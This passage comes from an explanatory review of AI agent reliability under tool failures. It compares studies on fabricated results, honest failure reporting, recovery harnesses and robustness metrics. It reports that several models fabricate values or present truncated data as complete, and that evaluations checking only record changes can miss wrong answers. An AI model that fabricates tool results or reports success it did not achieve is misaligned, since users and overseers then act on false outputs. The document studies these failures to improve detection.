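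A simpler method is to give the model a way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues told their model to state before each answer whether it had retrieved a usable value, which reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. All the tool results in that benchmark were unusable, so it didn't test how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result. The instruction may also help little with the sales table, because a model that hasn't noticed the missing rows would report success. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but went from 38% to 40% with partial data.

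Other checks can do better if they have suitable information. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that chooses a recovery action to suit the failure. For example, it might retry after a timeout but fetch new data if the old data is out of date. With only one recovery attempt allowed, it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for a harness that could only retry. In a separate test with plausible wrong results, a verification step reduced undetected wrong answers to zero. But this was a controlled experiment, and the harness recovers only from types of failure that its designers defined in advance.

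The tool itself may be the best place to handle truncation. Sethi and colleagues propose making silent failures explicit before the model sees the result. A file reader could report how many rows the file has and how many it returned. This would also help when nothing has broken. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) notes that a harness may cut long outputs to a fixed length, and such a harness can add a notice that data is missing.

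### What a ratio to normal accuracy hides

Fault robustness is the fraction of its accuracy that an agent keeps when its tools fail. An agent whose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, and one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. The second agent is less robust by this measure, but it is still right far more often during tool failures.

The ratio also does not distinguish between kinds of incorrect outcomes. The last column of the next table, calculated from Kaynar and colleagues' results, shows how often the agent was wrong when it stated a result.

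| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Stated results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |

If DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had a normal accuracy of 80%, their ratios would be 0.85 and 0.79. These look close, although Claude Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. An admitted failure delays the company, but a fabricated sales total may go straight into its accounts. Suresh Babu and Agrawal therefore report a separate silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that contain errors the system did not detect.

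Some agents avoid tool failures by not using their tools. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent converted units from memory instead of calling the conversion tool, so no fault in the tool could affect it. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Working from memory is enough for converting miles to kilometres but not for looking up last month's sales.

A test that checks only what the agent changed can also miss wrong answers, because a wrong number that an agent only reads and repeats to the user leaves every record unchanged. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left files, bookings and other records in the same state as a run without faults. By this measure, quietly wrong values seemed to do almost no harm, since 60.4% of runs with one recovered, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without any fault. But agents had failed to notice the wrong value in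 41% of these runs.

### Applying the results to newer models

Most of these experiments used smaller or older models, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models handle tool failures better, since Llama-3.1-70B recovered more often and fabricated less than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Kraishan cites a study, PALADIN, in which training on failures raised agents' recovery rate from about 24% to 90%.

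Newer models seem to handle some obvious failures well. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the researchers removed a tool the agent needed to check whether disaster relief supplies were available. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 said the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. A single case doesn't establish a failure rate, and a missing tool is easier to notice than missing rows.

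The evidence on reasoning is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models from the same families, the reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often, but recovered at about the same rate. Kraishan told both kinds of model to work step by step, so the two experiments made different comparisons. Some written reasoning may help even if longer reasoning before the answer adds nothing. DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, still fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with the partial-data fault.

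If a truncated table looks exactly like a complete but shorter one, no model, however capable, can tell them apart from the table alone. A more capable model might query the database for a row count, or find that last month's table was twice as long. But these checks help only if the count or the older table is available and unaffected by the same fault.
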